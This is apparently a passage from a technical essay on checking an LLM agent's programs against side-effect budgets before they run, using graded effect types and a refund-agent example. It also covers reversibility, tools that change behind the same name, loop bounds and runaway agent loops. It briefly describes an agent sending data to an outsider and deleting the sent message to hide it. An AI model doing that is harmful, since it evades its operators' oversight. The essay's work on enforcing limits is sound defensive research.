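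That order makes sense for preventing data theft but works badly for the refund agent. Emails and refunds both reach customers, so they are level 4. If the shop treats its customer database as its own, `purge_record` is only level 3. Any limit high enough to let the agent send an email would then also let it erase records. The shop's budget avoids this by giving deletions a separate entry.

Only a sequence of calls can be level 6, so a checker that takes the maximum over single actions will never report it. If an agent performs a level 2 action and then a level 4 action, the maximum is 4, the same as for the second action alone. Three frontier models made the same mistake when they graded runs from a log. They scored every level 6 run as level 4, though there were only three.

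The definition of level 6 doesn't cover the scale's own example, an agent that sends data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. The paper's table of tools puts sending at level 4 and deleting at level 3, so severity falls and the written rule doesn't apply. The deletion is worse than its level suggests because it hides the sending, and a severity number doesn't record that.

A grade can detect rising severity if it keeps more than the maximum. For code with at least one consequential action, let a be the lowest level, b the highest, and r whether a later action is ever more severe than an earlier one. One step after another then combines as

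(a, b, r)·(a′, b′, r′) = (min(a, a′), max(b, b′), r or r′ or a < b′)

But the shop puts messages at level 1 and payments at level 2, so this grade flags every program that emails a customer and then pays a refund. Owiredu-Ashley avoids such false alarms by counting only actions that advance the attacker's known goal. A checker can't do this because it doesn't have that information before the program runs.

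### Testing the label "reversible"

Severity scales and MCP's hints both depend on whether an action can be undone, so they need a definition of "reversible". Chen (2026) calls a change to the outside world reversible only if the agent alone can undo it within time and cost limits fixed by contract. The definition comes from *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper on insuring individual agent actions.

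Issuing a refund fails this test because the agent needs the customer to return the money. Erasing a record fails if only a technician can restore it from backup. Saving a draft email passes. Chen also assigns each action a safer substitute in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or drafting a payment for approval instead of making it.

The label also depends on the system around the tool. Owiredu-Ashley classifies adding text to a file as irreversible because the drive used in the test keeps no earlier versions, and notes that it would be reversible on a drive that does. Wei and Xiong put writes in a middle class if a later action can compensate for them at some cost. They class disclosures, physical actions and most spending as irreversible, and granting authority for these requires fresh human approval.

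Trying to undo an action can also cause harm. Trofimov and Novikov consider an agent that pays an invoice and gets no confirmation. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. Even a successful reversal can come too late, as when a supplier has already acted on an offer that the agent then withdraws. Trofimov and Novikov argue that a single scale of reversibility is not enough, because tools also differ in whether a repeated call is safe and whether the order of two calls matters.

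*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests whether agents undo their mistakes when they can. It collects 129 errors that agents made while attempting benchmark tasks, restores the situation just after each error, and has other models continue from there. A complete recovery means fixing the error, preserving everything that needed protection and finishing the task. In tasks with a user, the agent must also follow policy and tell the user about the error.

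The best of the 12 models, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16 percent of its runs without help and in 27 percent with repair guidance. The researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved 15 unfixable and couldn't settle the other 57. Even among the errors with a demonstrated fix, there were 12 that no model corrected. Most of the models were open-weight, and newer agents may do better. Still, these results are a strong reason to count a reversible action in full, because counting it for less would assume a repair that usually didn't happen.

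### The refund agent's signatures

Written as types, the shop's table of tools becomes four signatures, with grades in the order emails, dollars, deletions:

```
lookup_order : OrderNumber          → T[0, 0, 0]  Order
send_email   : (Customer, Text)     → T[1, 0, 0]  Confirmation
refund       : (OrderNumber, Price) → T[0, 50, 0] Confirmation
purge_record : Customer             → T[0, 0, 1]  Confirmation
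```

Each one is sound only under certain conditions:

- **`lookup_order`** must only read. If looking up an order sends the customer a "we're on it" message, its first entry should be 1.
- **`send_email`** must send a single message. If the shop counts recipients instead, the tool must also reject mailing lists.
- **`refund`** must enforce the 50-dollar cap itself, and the payment company must not send receipts. Retries matter too. If the tool tries again after a timeout and the company doesn't recognise the repeat, one call can pay 100 dollars.
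- **`purge_record`** may delete linked orders along with the customer, in which case 1 is too low. For this job the error is harmless, because the limit is zero and any positive number leads to rejection.

Now suppose the payment company does email a receipt for each refund and the shop doesn't know. The agent writes a program that emails twelve customers and refunds ten of them. The checker computes (12, 500, 0), which is within the budget of (20, 500, 0), and accepts the program. Customers receive 22 emails. With the correct signature for `refund`, (1, 50, 0), the checker would have computed (22, 500, 0) and rejected the program.

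A runtime meter might miss this. If it counts emails from each call's signature, it also counts twelve, because the receipts never pass through it. Wei and Xiong warn that a wrong contract breaks soundness silently. They recommend that anyone who detects a violation revoke the whole contract rather than block one call, since other calls would still rely on the contract.

### Tools that change behind the same name

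A correct signature can become wrong when the tool changes. If the payment company raises the cap from 50 to 200 dollars and the shop has no wrapper of its own, an accepted program with ten refunds could pay out 2,000 dollars. Changes to tools are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1 percent.

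Wei and Xiong tie each contract to a version of the service, so a contract for version 3 never authorises a call to version 4. This works only if the version number changes whenever the service's behaviour does. The service's operator, or an auditor it authorises, signs the contract, and a public log records every contract and revocation.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, and seven began to give different responses although the version number stayed the same. A different response doesn't prove a different side effect, but it does show that a fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. A fingerprint of the tool's name, description and input format doesn't guarantee it either, because the code can change while all three stay the same.

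One way to detect a tool that has changed since the user approved it is to record its answers to a set of test inputs at approval, then repeat a random selection of those tests before later use. In a trial with an agent, this cut the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16. The check compares only responses, so it would miss a tool that starts emailing receipts but returns the same confirmation. Testing `refund` this way would also pay out real money unless the payment company offered a test account.

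## Adding up a program's effects before it runs

Once every tool has a signature, a checker can compute a grade for a whole program from its text. It starts with single tool calls and combines their grades, working outwards until one grade covers the whole program. Each construct in the language, such as an if-statement or a function call, has a typing rule for combining grades.

### The typing rules

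*Effects and Coeffects in Call-By-Push-Value (Extended Version)* (Torczon, Suárez Acevedo and colleagues, 2023) gives rules of this kind for small functional languages. The only side effect in its examples is a clock tick, but all the rules except the one for the tick work for any preordered monoid. Adapting them to the refund agent means replacing the tick rule with one rule for each of the shop's four tool signatures and keeping the other rules unchanged.

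The table lists the main rules. Its middle column holds the grades that the checker has already found for the parts.

| Piece of code | Grades of its parts | Its own grade |
|---|---|---|
| a constant or a variable | none | 0 |
| e₁ followed by e₂ | m for e₁, n for e₂ | m·n |
| if c then e₁ else e₂ | k for c, m for e₁, n for e₂ | k·(m ∨ n) |
| the definition of a function with body e | m for e | 0 |
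| a call f(a) | k for f, m for a, n for the body of f | k·m·n |

In the third row, k comes first because the program evaluates the condition before it picks a branch. Instead of using a join, Torczon and colleagues require both branches to have the same grade, and a separate rule lets the checker raise any grade to a larger one. The smallest grade to which both branches can be raised is their join, so the result is the same.

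A function's side effects happen only when the program calls it, so its definition has grade 0. The checker records the grade of the body, called the latent grade, in the function's type. Java's `throws` clause is similar. As *A Generic Approach to Flow-Sensitive Polymorphic Effects (Extended Version)* (2017) explains, the clause lists the exceptions that running a method can raise, and the method's callers have to allow for them.

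The shop's signatures already contain latent grades. In `refund : (OrderNumber, Price) → T[0, 50, 0] Confirmation`, the latent grade is (0, 50, 0). An older notation, which Kellison sets beside the graded monad, writes it on the arrow instead, as in `A →[m] B`. With that notation, and with a vertical bar before the grade of each piece of code, the last two rows of the table look like this:

```
    x : A  ⊢  e : B | m                 f : A →[n] B | k      a : A | m
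 ──────────────────────────            ─────────────────────────────────
  (x ↦ e) : A →[m] B | 0                      f(a) : B | k·m·n
```

The checker must establish what is above each line before it can conclude what is below. The symbol ⊢ means "given", so the first rule begins "given an x of type A, the body e produces a B with side effects within m".

The checker then accepts the whole program if its grade m satisfies m ≤ budget, and rejects it otherwise.

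### The refund agent in full

Suppose the shop now refunds only parcels that are more than a week late and sends the other customers an apology. The agent writes a function for one order, and the comments give the grade of each part:

```
def handle(n):
    order = lookup_order(n)                          # (0, 0, 0)
    if order.days_late > 7:                          # (0, 0, 0)
        send_email(order.customer, "Refund coming.") # (1, 0, 0)
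        refund(n, order.price)                       # (0, 50, 0)
    else:
        send_email(order.customer, "We're sorry.")   # (1, 0, 0)
```

The first branch is a sequence, so its grades add up to (1, 0, 0)·(0, 50, 0) = (1, 50, 0). The second branch has grade (1, 0, 0). Their join takes the larger number in each entry:

(1, 50, 0) ∨ (1, 0, 0) = (1, 50, 0)

The lookup and the condition add nothing, so the body of `handle` has grade (1, 50, 0), and this becomes the function's latent grade. From here on, the checker no longer needs the body. A program that handles eight orders, with the calls written out one after another, has the grade

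(1, 50, 0)·(1, 50, 0)· … ·(1, 50, 0) = (8, 400, 0)

The budget is (20, 500, 0). Since 8 ≤ 20, 400 ≤ 500 and 0 ≤ 0, the checker accepts the program. Two more orders would bring the total to (10, 500, 0), which is at the dollar limit, and the checker would reject the program if it had an eleventh. The program has to write out each call here because loops need their own rule. In the simplest case, a loop of at most n steps that makes one paid call per step costs at most n times the most expensive call. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) gives this bound for agent loops.

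Now the agent adds a line that calls `purge_record` on the last customer. The grade becomes (8, 400, 1), and the checker rejects the program because one deletion exceeds the limit of 0. The twelve unused emails and the spare 100 dollars make no difference, since the order on vectors compares each entry separately. Moving the call into a branch that runs only when a customer's name is empty doesn't help, because the join still includes the deletion, even if no customer in the database has an empty name. The checker doesn't work out which conditions come true, so the agent has to remove the call.

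### Budget, bound and actual cost

Mannucci and Thuro's 2025 paper on resource-bounded types writes r for the budget, b for the bound and k for the actual cost. Say that three of the eight parcels turn out to be more than a week late and that each of those orders cost 30 dollars:

| Quantity | Fixed by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Budget r | the shop, before the task | (20, 500, 0) |
| Bound b | the checker, from the program's text | (8, 400, 0) |
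| Actual cost k | the run | (8, 90, 0) |

The shop wants k ≤ r, but nobody knows k in advance. This follows if k ≤ b and b ≤ r. Researchers prove once, as a theorem, that k ≤ b holds for every program in the language. The checker then tests whether b ≤ r for each program.

Mannucci and Thuro call this theorem cost soundness. In the 2025 paper, it applies to programs without recursion that define every variable they use. If such a program has bound b and a run ends with cost k, then k ≤ b. The cost k comes from a mathematical model of execution that adds a set amount for each kind of step, so applying the theorem to refunds requires a sound signature for `refund`.

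The comparison b ≤ r is easy to overlook when turning a theory into a tool. In *Resource-Bounded Martin-Löf Type Theory*, Mannucci and Thuro (2026) extend their system to types that can depend on values. They call the budget r in their rules "operationally inert", meaning that no rule uses it to stop a program whose bound is too large. However, another rule lets a program with bound b and result type A have the type □ₛ A only if b ≤ s. If an application required programs of type □₍₂₀,₅₀₀,₀₎ `Report`, for example, the ordinary type check would compare their bounds with the shop's budget.

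### Calling a function argument twice

The function rules are where a bound most easily goes wrong. Consider a helper that takes a function and calls it twice:

```
def twice(f):
    f()
    f()

def pay():
    refund(1041, 50)

twice(pay)
```

The program pays out 100 dollars. Under the rules in the 2025 paper, the bound is 50. Three features of those rules produce this result, leaving aside the small fixed charge for making a call:

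- A variable costs nothing, and inside `twice` the function `f` is just a variable.
- The arrow in a function's type has no cost on it, so the two calls to `f` add nothing and the bound for `twice` is 0.
- The rule for defining a function gives the function itself the bound of its body, so `pay` has a bound of 50 even before anyone calls it.

The bound for `twice(pay)` is then the sum of the bounds of its two parts, 0 + 50 = 50 dollars. A helper that called its argument twelve times would still have a bound of 50 dollars but would pay out 600, so no fixed safety margin would be enough.

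The example also works without refunds, in the paper's own language, if each function call counts as 1 and the argument is a function whose body makes fifty calls. The rules give a bound of 53, made up of the argument's fifty calls, the two calls in the helper and the call to the helper, but the run makes 103 calls.

This is a counterexample to the cost soundness theorem as the 2025 paper states it. The program has no recursion and defines all its variables, and k is larger than b. The proof relies on the bound for a function's body staying valid after a value replaces the variable. It does if the value is a number, but if the value is a function, each call to it in the body can run more code, which the bound doesn't count.

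The theorem appears safe for programs that pass only plain data to their functions, but few useful programs do. In a language this small, even naming a function and then calling it by name amounts to passing it as an argument. A program that defines `pay` and then calls `pay()` twice therefore has the same problem, even without a helper. For the shop, a program with its repeated steps moved into a function could get a lower bound than one with the same steps written out.

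The faulty rule, which gives a function the grade of its body, is sound in call-by-push-value, the language that Torczon and colleagues study. It is sound there because functions are not values, so a program can't store one or pass it along without first wrapping it in a suspended computation, whose type includes the latent grade. The 2025 rules treat functions as ordinary values but have no such wrapper, so the grade is lost once a variable stands for the function.

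### Writing the cost on the arrow

The repair is to put the latent grade on the arrow, as in the rules at the start of this section. Defining `pay` now costs nothing, and its type is `() →[50] ()`, counting only dollars. Inside `twice`, the variable `f` has that type, so each call to `f` adds 50 and the body comes to 100:

```
pay   : () →[50] ()
twice : (() →[50] ()) →[100] ()
```

The call `twice(pay)` adds 0 for `twice`, 0 for `pay` and 100 for running the body. The bound of 100 dollars equals what the program spends. The bound of 103 for the example with fifty calls is also correct.

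Mannucci and Thuro use these rules in their 2026 system, where defining a function adds nothing to the total and calling it adds the amount on the arrow in its type. That amount may depend on the function's argument. For example, the type of `refund` could add the exact amount passed to it, so if the program's text specifies a refund of 20 dollars, the call would count as 20 instead of 50.

The 2026 paper doesn't present the change as a correction. According to one of its propositions, the new rules reduce to those of 2025 when dependent types and the other additions are removed. This isn't true for functions, because the old rules attach the effects of the body to the function itself, while the new ones attach them to the arrow in the function's type. Anyone who relied on that proposition to justify the older system would bring back the error in `twice`.

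The new version of the theorem is also stronger, since it states that every program the rules accept finishes and stays within the bound. Its printed proof has a gap. The proof is by induction on how the checker derived the program's type, so it can assume the result for the program's parts. At a function call, it assumes the result for the function's body with the argument filled in, but that code isn't one of the program's original parts and can be larger than any of them when the argument is a function. The gap doesn't show that the theorem is false, and there is a well-known method for closing it.

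Torczon and colleagues use that method, known as a logical relation. They first define what makes a piece of code well-behaved for its type. A function is well-behaved if, whenever it receives a well-behaved argument, its body finishes and stays within the latent grade. They then show for each typing rule that code built from well-behaved parts is also well-behaved. This holds even when a function is passed as an argument, because the definition covers what happens when the receiving code calls it. They also checked the proofs with Coq, a program that verifies every step.

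The paper's soundness theorem states that if a program returns a value and has grade φ, it finishes with actual side effects φ₁ ≤ φ. The proof is for call-by-push-value, but the paper also translates programs into it from a more conventional language with latent grades on its function arrows, and proves that the translation preserves types and grades. These results are the best available support for the rules in this section, though they cover only languages without loops and with one kind of side effect.

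Even with these rules, the grade of a program leaves out one thing. A program can return a function without calling it:

```
def later():
    refund(1041, 50)
return later
```

This program correctly has grade (0, 0, 0), because running it pays nobody. But it returns a function, and if the shop's application calls that function, the call pays out 50 dollars that the comparison with the budget didn't include. The type of the result shows the function's latent grade, (0, 50, 0), so an application should either refuse results that contain functions or check their latent grades before calling them.

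### The same mistake in a working language

Lex, a programming language with built-in permissions for agent operations such as calling language models and MCP servers, had a similar fault. A function in Lex can declare a budget, as in `[budget(10)]`. Before a program ran, the checker added up the declared budgets of all its functions and compared the sum with a ceiling set by the operator. It counted each function's budget once, no matter how many times the program called that function.

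In the developers' test program, a function called `step` declares a budget of 10. Another, `run_twice`, also declares 10 but calls `step` twice, so it uses 20. The type checker accepts both declarations. If a main function with a declared budget of 10 called `step` a hundred times, the program would use 1,000, although its declared budgets would add up to 20.

The sum can also be too high because it includes the budgets of functions that the program never calls. A large library with many small budgets could therefore exceed the ceiling before any of its code runs.

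The developers fixed the budget overruns with a runtime meter. Each function call now deducts the function's declared budget from a shared pool, and the runtime blocks any call that would take the pool below zero. With a ceiling of 15, the second call to `step` fails. The next release of Lex still adds up each declaration only once before the run, so this advance check remains a poor estimate of how much budget the program will use.

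A sequencing rule for amounts would have found the problem before `step` ran at all. The rule gives the body of `run_twice` a grade of 10 + 10 = 20, which is more than the declared 10, so the program would not compile.

### Checking a library function once

The type of `twice` given above accepts only functions with a latent grade of at most 50 dollars and no other effects, so it can't accept a function that sends an email. Writing another `twice` for emails, and a third for refunds with emails, would be tedious, and all the copies would have the same body.

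Grade polymorphism avoids the copies by putting a variable in place of the number:

```
twice : for every grade g,  (() →[g] ()) →[g·g] ()
```

The checker examines the body of `twice` once, treating g as an unknown grade. Each call to `f` adds g, and the sequencing rule makes the total g·g. Nothing in this derivation depends on what g is, so the type is valid for every grade. When a program uses `twice`, the checker only fills in the variable:

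| Argument | g | Grade of the call |
|---|---|---|
| a function that refunds one order | (0, 50, 0) | (0, 100, 0) |
| a function that sends one email | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| a function that does both | (1, 50, 0) | (2, 100, 0) |

A more practical example is `retry`, a helper that calls a function until it succeeds, up to three times. Its latent grade is g·g·g, so retrying a refund counts as 150 dollars. The bound has to cover the case where the payment goes through each time but the confirmation gets lost. The shop might still find this excessive if the first attempt nearly always works.

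Several existing languages have polymorphism for sets of effects, and it would be tempting to reuse their libraries with numbers in place of labels. That would be unsafe. The documentation in AILANG's *Effect System* describes a language that requires functions to declare their side effects, and it happens to include `twice` as an example:

```
func twice[e](f: () -> () ! e) -> () ! e {
  f();
  f()
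}
```

The part after each exclamation mark is the effect, so this type gives `twice` the same effect `e` as its argument. That is correct when effects are sets, because repeating an effect doesn't change the set. If effects are amounts, the result should be e·e, and the type understates the total by half. Anyone who adds amounts to a language like AILANG therefore has to recheck the type of every library function that takes another function as an argument, even though the code hasn't changed.

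The usual objection to effect polymorphism is that it clutters the types. *Modal Effect Types* (2024) points out that every function that takes another function as an argument needs effect annotations, even if it has no effects of its own. It proposes leaving effects out of function types and instead tracking which effects the surrounding code permits. This suits a permission to send email, which doesn't change with use. It's less suited to a limit of 20 emails, because the checker must also determine how often a function calls its argument.

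*Let Functions Speak* (2026) discusses another shorthand, which Rytz and colleagues sketched in 2012. A programmer writes `pure(f)` to declare that a function has no effects except those of its argument `f`. The declaration shows where the effects come from but not how many times they happen, so it can't distinguish a helper that calls `f` once from `twice`. As possible future work, the 2026 paper outlines an operator, Eff, that takes the latent effect from the argument's type and combines it in sequence like any other effect. The effect of `twice` would then be Eff(F) followed by Eff(F), where F is the type of `f`. This would give the right count without a separate variable for the grade.

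The clutter is probably a small problem for an agent. The library's maintainers write its polymorphic types once. The programs the model writes are mostly calls, and the checker can compute their grades without annotations, as it did for the eight orders.

### Combining checked parts

These checks are composable, meaning the checker can compute a whole program's grade from the grades of its parts without rereading their code. A shop can check `handle` when adding it to its library and afterwards keep only the type. If a developer later rewrites `handle` so that it sends one email and pays at most 30 dollars, the new grade is (1, 30, 0). Because combining grades preserves their order, every program that passed with the old version still passes, and nobody has to check it again.

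The price of composability is that each part loses its connection with the others. Suppose the agent handles one order in two separate steps:

```
if order.days_late > 7:
    refund(n, order.price)
if order.days_late <= 7:
    refund(n, 10)
```

Exactly one of the two refunds happens, so the program never pays out more than 50 dollars. But the checker grades the two if-statements separately, gives each one (0, 50, 0), and adds the grades to get 100 dollars. A single if-statement with an else-branch behaves the same way, and the join then gives 50 dollars. When the checker rejects a program for this reason, the agent can often fix it by rearranging the code without changing what it does for customers.

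Two programs that each pass the check may exceed the budget together, so the checker has to add their grades. For example, two programs with grade (8, 400, 0) each fit a budget of (20, 500, 0), but their combined grade is (16, 800, 0). If the agent writes the second program after the first has run, the checker has to compare it with what remains of the budget. Subtracting the first program's bound leaves (12, 100, 0), which is safe but needlessly rules out the second program if the first paid out only 90 dollars. Subtracting the actual payments instead leaves (12, 410, 0), which is enough to accept the second program. The actual payments can't be determined from either program's text, so the shop needs a runtime meter that records them.

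## Loops and amounts known only at run time

So far the refund agent has written out its calls one by one. A real backlog comes from a database query, so the agent would write a loop instead:

```
for n in late_orders(limit=12):      # a read-only query, at most 12 results
    handle(n)                        # (1, 50, 0)
```

`handle` emails every customer and refunds only parcels that are more than a week late. The checker multiplies the latent grade of `handle` by twelve, gets (12, 600, 0), and rejects the program because 600 dollars exceeds the limit of 500. But if only three of the twelve parcels are that late, the program pays out at most 150 dollars. The number of orders the query will return, how many of them will qualify and what each one cost are known only at run time.

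### Capping the number of repetitions

*Graded Hoare Logic and its Categorical Semantics* (Gaboardi, Katsumata and colleagues, 2020) gives a grading rule for loops. If the body has grade m and the loop runs N times, the loop has grade mᴺ, meaning m combined with itself N times. For a body with a grade of 50 dollars, this is N × 50. The rule applies only if the checker can establish N before the run, and Gaboardi and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to use when the count depends on data. Without N, the checker has to take the join of m⁰, m¹, m² and so on. For dollars, this join is infinite because no finite amount bounds every multiple of 50.

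A checker can enforce a limit of zero without knowing how many times a loop will run. The body of this loop deletes nothing, and zero added to itself any number of times is still zero, so the checker can enforce the ban on `purge_record` even if the loop might run forever.

For emails and dollars, the simplest remedy is a cap. Changing the 12 in the query to 10 gives (10, 500, 0), which the checker accepts. Two customers then get no answer, even on a day when the shop owes only three refunds. It's better to put the cap on the refunds:

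```
orders = [lookup_order(n) for n in late_orders(limit=12)]
due = [o for o in orders if o.days_late > 7][:10]    # keep at most 10
for o in orders:
    send_email(o.customer, message(o in due))        # at most 12 emails
for o in due:
    refund(o.number, o.price)                        # at most 500 dollars
```

Here `message` picks either the text that promises a refund or the one that only apologises. The total is (12, 500, 0), so the program passes, and every customer gets an email. It goes wrong only if eleven or twelve parcels qualify, because the last one or two customers then get an apology instead of a refund. The checker needs only a rule that `[:10]` leaves at most ten items, but the agent has to find the rearrangement.

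### Grades that mention sizes and amounts

A grade can also be a formula. Refinement types attach logical conditions to ordinary types, and dependent types can mention the program's own values. *Refinements of Futures Past* (2021) has an example in which a program applies a function of cost n to every item in a list `xs`. The checker verifies automatically that this costs n × len xs. For the refund agent, the corresponding type would be:

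```
handle_all : (xs : List OrderNumber) → T[len xs, 50 · len xs, 0] ()
```

The checker can't compare 50 · len xs with 500 until it knows something about the length of the list. The program can supply that knowledge with a test:

```
if len(xs) <= 10:
    handle_all(xs)
```

Inside the branch, the checker can assume that the list has at most ten items, so the bound is 500 dollars and the program passes. The test runs before the first email goes out, so if it fails, the agent has done nothing yet and can write a different program.

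This formula still counts 50 dollars for every order, including those that get only an apology. Knoth, Polikarpova and colleagues (2019), in *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis*, show how to count only some items. In one of their examples, inserting a number x into a sorted list takes one step for each item smaller than x. They write the cost of an item ν as ite(ν < x, 1, 0), which means 1 if ν is smaller than x and 0 otherwise. The equivalent for refunds is

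ite(ν.days_late > 7, 50, 0)

which adds up to 150 dollars when three orders qualify. Replacing 50 with ν.price would make the bound exact, provided that `refund` pays the price it receives. The program would look up all the orders, add up what it owes, and go ahead only if the sum is at most 500.

Knoth and colleagues check such formulas automatically by passing inequalities to a solver, but someone has to write the formulas. Their soundness proof covers a small language whose conditions concern only the lengths of lists, so it would need to be extended to cover the refund version. Mannucci and Thuro's 2025 system has no recursion. They prove the bound for binary search as a separate theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and list automatic bounds that depend on size as future work.

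### Amortized analysis

Automatic amortized resource analysis can find many of these formulas without help. Hofmann and Jost introduced the method for memory use. It assigns the program's data a notional quantity called potential. Every step that uses a resource must reduce the potential by at least as much, so the potential at the start is an upper bound on the total use.

Chu, Guo and Hoffmann (2026), in *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis*, describe the current form of the method. A list type can give each item q units of potential, which makes q × (length of the list) in total. If items come in several variants, each variant can have its own amount. Suppose the program has tagged each order as "due" or "not due". With 50 units on each due order and none on the others, the potential of the list is

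Φ(list) = 50 × (number of due orders)

For a list of four orders, three of them due, the loop runs like this:

| Next order | Potential it releases | Most the step can pay out | Potential left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 150 |
| due | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| not due | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| due | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| due | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The analysis finds the numbers 50 and 0 by assigning unknown amounts, a to a due order and b to the others, and collecting a constraint from each step. The refund requires a ≥ 50, and the branch without a refund requires b ≥ 0. Linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a quantity under such constraints, then gives a = 50 and b = 0.

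Chu and colleagues extended the method to exception handlers, the code that runs when a call fails. An agent needs these if, for instance, it emails a supervisor whenever a refund fails. Their implementation found bounds for 20 test programs, 14 of which earlier methods could not handle. It also bounds peak use when a program gets resources back, so it could suit a shop that wants to count returned refunds. But it analyses Standard ML, while most agents write Python. The general problem is also undecidable, so any such analysis will miss the bounds of some programs that have them.

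Functions that store data cause another difficulty. Suppose the agent builds a function `pay_all` that stores the list of due orders and pays them when called. Two calls would pay everyone twice, although the list has only enough potential for one. Many earlier systems therefore fix the number of permitted calls when the programmer defines the function. *Dependently-Typed AARA* (Xu and Wang, 2026) separates the potential from the list and writes it into the function's type, so that each call requires a fresh 50 × length(due) units of potential. A program can then call the function as many times as its available potential covers. This makes the checker more complicated, because it has to compute with expressions such as length(due) inside types.

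Amortized analysis replaces 600 with 50 × (number of due orders), but that number depends on the database, so the program still needs a cap or a test.

### Unknown effects

Gradual effect checking lets a program run even when the checker can't determine all of its effects. *Gradual type-and-effect systems* (Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and Tanter, 2016) introduces an unknown effect, written ¿. In the paper's example, a function g overwrites a stored value if a condition y is true and otherwise has no effect. Another function, h, accepts only functions that do no more than read or allocate memory. An ordinary effect checker rejects h(g), even if the programmer knows that y is false. Once the programmer marks the overwriting branch with ¿, the checker accepts h(g). If y is true at run time, the program stops with an error just before the write. The checker still rejects a program that is certain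 to violate an effect restriction, such as one that passes h a function declared to write.

The refund agent could use ¿ to mark the branch that calls `purge_record` when a customer's name is empty, which the checker rejected although the branch might never run. The program then passes the check, and if it reaches a customer without a name, it stops before the deletion. By then, only the customers earlier in the list have received their emails and refunds. A static check would have rejected the program before it sent any.

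The run-time checks also add overhead, since every value in the main version of the system carries extra information for them. Bañados Schwerter and colleagues offer a second version that is less precise but doesn't need this information. They contrast both versions with an annotation in a Scala effect checker that turns checking off without adding a run-time test. *Gradual Typing for Effect Handlers* (2023) brings a similar mixture of checks to a language with effect handlers.

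A run-time check on an amount has to keep a running total, whereas a check on a permission only has to test whether the effect is allowed. *Gradual Sensitivity Typing* (2023) does something comparable for sensitivity, the quantity behind the privacy budgets in Fuzz. It attaches to each value a record of the sensitivity of the computation that produced it. A shop could track dollars this way and give its loop the grade (12, ¿, 0). The checker would verify the limits on emails and deletions before the run, and a runtime meter would enforce the limit of 500 dollars.

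### Declared and enforced limits

There is usually another loop around the model itself. The agent's software calls the model, runs what it wrote, shows it the result and calls it again. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, propose a design for this outer loop. In each attempt, a worker (the agent) does some work and then a gate, a separate check that the worker can't alter, decides whether the work is acceptable. The loop's author declares four limits in a file before the run:

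| Setting | Symbol | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| `max_iterations` | m | the number of attempts |
| `no_progress_window` | w | attempts in a row that make no progress |
| `max_wallclock_s` | W | running time in seconds |
| `max_tokens` | | tokens used across all attempts |

The number of attempts is at most

min{m, w + j*}

where j* is the number of the last attempt that made progress, or 0 if none did. Suppose m is 10 and w is 3. An agent that makes progress on its first two attempts and then gets stuck stops after 3 + 2 = 5 attempts. The bound matched the observed count exactly in all four tests of stalled loops. The worker in these tests was a script with a preset rate of progress, so they show that the software counts correctly and not how real agents behave.

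j* is unknown before the run, so an advance check can use only m. In places, the paper also describes j* as the number of attempts that made progress. That number equals j* when all the productive attempts come first, but is otherwise too low. If attempts 1 and 3 make progress and w is 3, the loop ends after attempt 6, but using the count would give 5.

Some tasks consist of several loops, and a failure in a later step can send the work back to an earlier one. The bound for such a task is (R + 1) times the sum of m over all its steps, where R is the maximum number of times the whole task may send work back. The task needs a single limit because, with separate limits, two steps could keep sending work back to each other and renewing each other's allowance.

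None of the four settings counts emails or refunds. A limit on attempts sets a side-effect budget only if the side effects of each attempt are also bounded. For example, if one attempt can use at most (4, 200, 0), two attempts can use at most (8, 400, 0).

Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that their own software didn't enforce a limit it declared. All 69 loops in their catalogue had a time limit, which appeared in the settings file, the start-up message and the final record. But the software checked it only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default elsewhere in the system stopped it. The faulty check had also hidden how unrealistic the limits were. Sixty-five loops allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, while the median turn of a real agent took 48 seconds.

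They now enforce the limit during each attempt. For every declared limit, they recommend asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. A shop should ask this about the 50-dollar cap inside `refund`, since every dollar figure the checker computes depends on that cap.

Even the repaired time limit, W, doesn't include the gate's own running time, G, so a run can take up to W + G. The designers never cut a gate short, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. The software they released sets G equal to W, so a run with a declared limit of 120 seconds can last 240 seconds.

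### Agent loops that never stop

Some agents have no effective limit on the outer loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault an infinite agentic loop. One of its examples is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the software adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again, with no cap on the number of tries.

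Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such loops without running the agent:

1. It reads the Python source and translates loops, model calls, tool calls and limits into a common format. This includes loops that eight popular agent frameworks create behind the scenes.
2. It builds a graph of these elements and finds the cycles, the paths that lead back to where they started.
3. It keeps cycles that repeat something costly or keep adding to the agent's stored state, and drops those with a limit that covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a cap on an inner loop that an outer loop can restart.
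4. A language model reviews the remaining candidates and removes likely false alarms.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects. The third step left 340 candidates and the fourth left 74. Two researchers reviewed each of the 74 by hand and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 percent. In the six false alarms, the tool had missed an effective limit, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

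Precision doesn't measure how many faults the tool missed. Hou and colleagues checked the alerts from two other detectors based on language models and found seven more, so 68 is a minimum. The language model's filtering also varies between runs. Three runs with the same settings found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults.

Of the 68 faults, 65 could run up the bill for model calls, while only five could exhaust the rate limit of an outside tool. The study is therefore better evidence of wasted tokens than of repeated emails or payments. A grade checker would be stricter than IAL-Scan in one respect. It would give an infinite grade to any uncapped loop containing `refund` and reject it, even if the loop would have stopped after two passes.

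### Agents that replan

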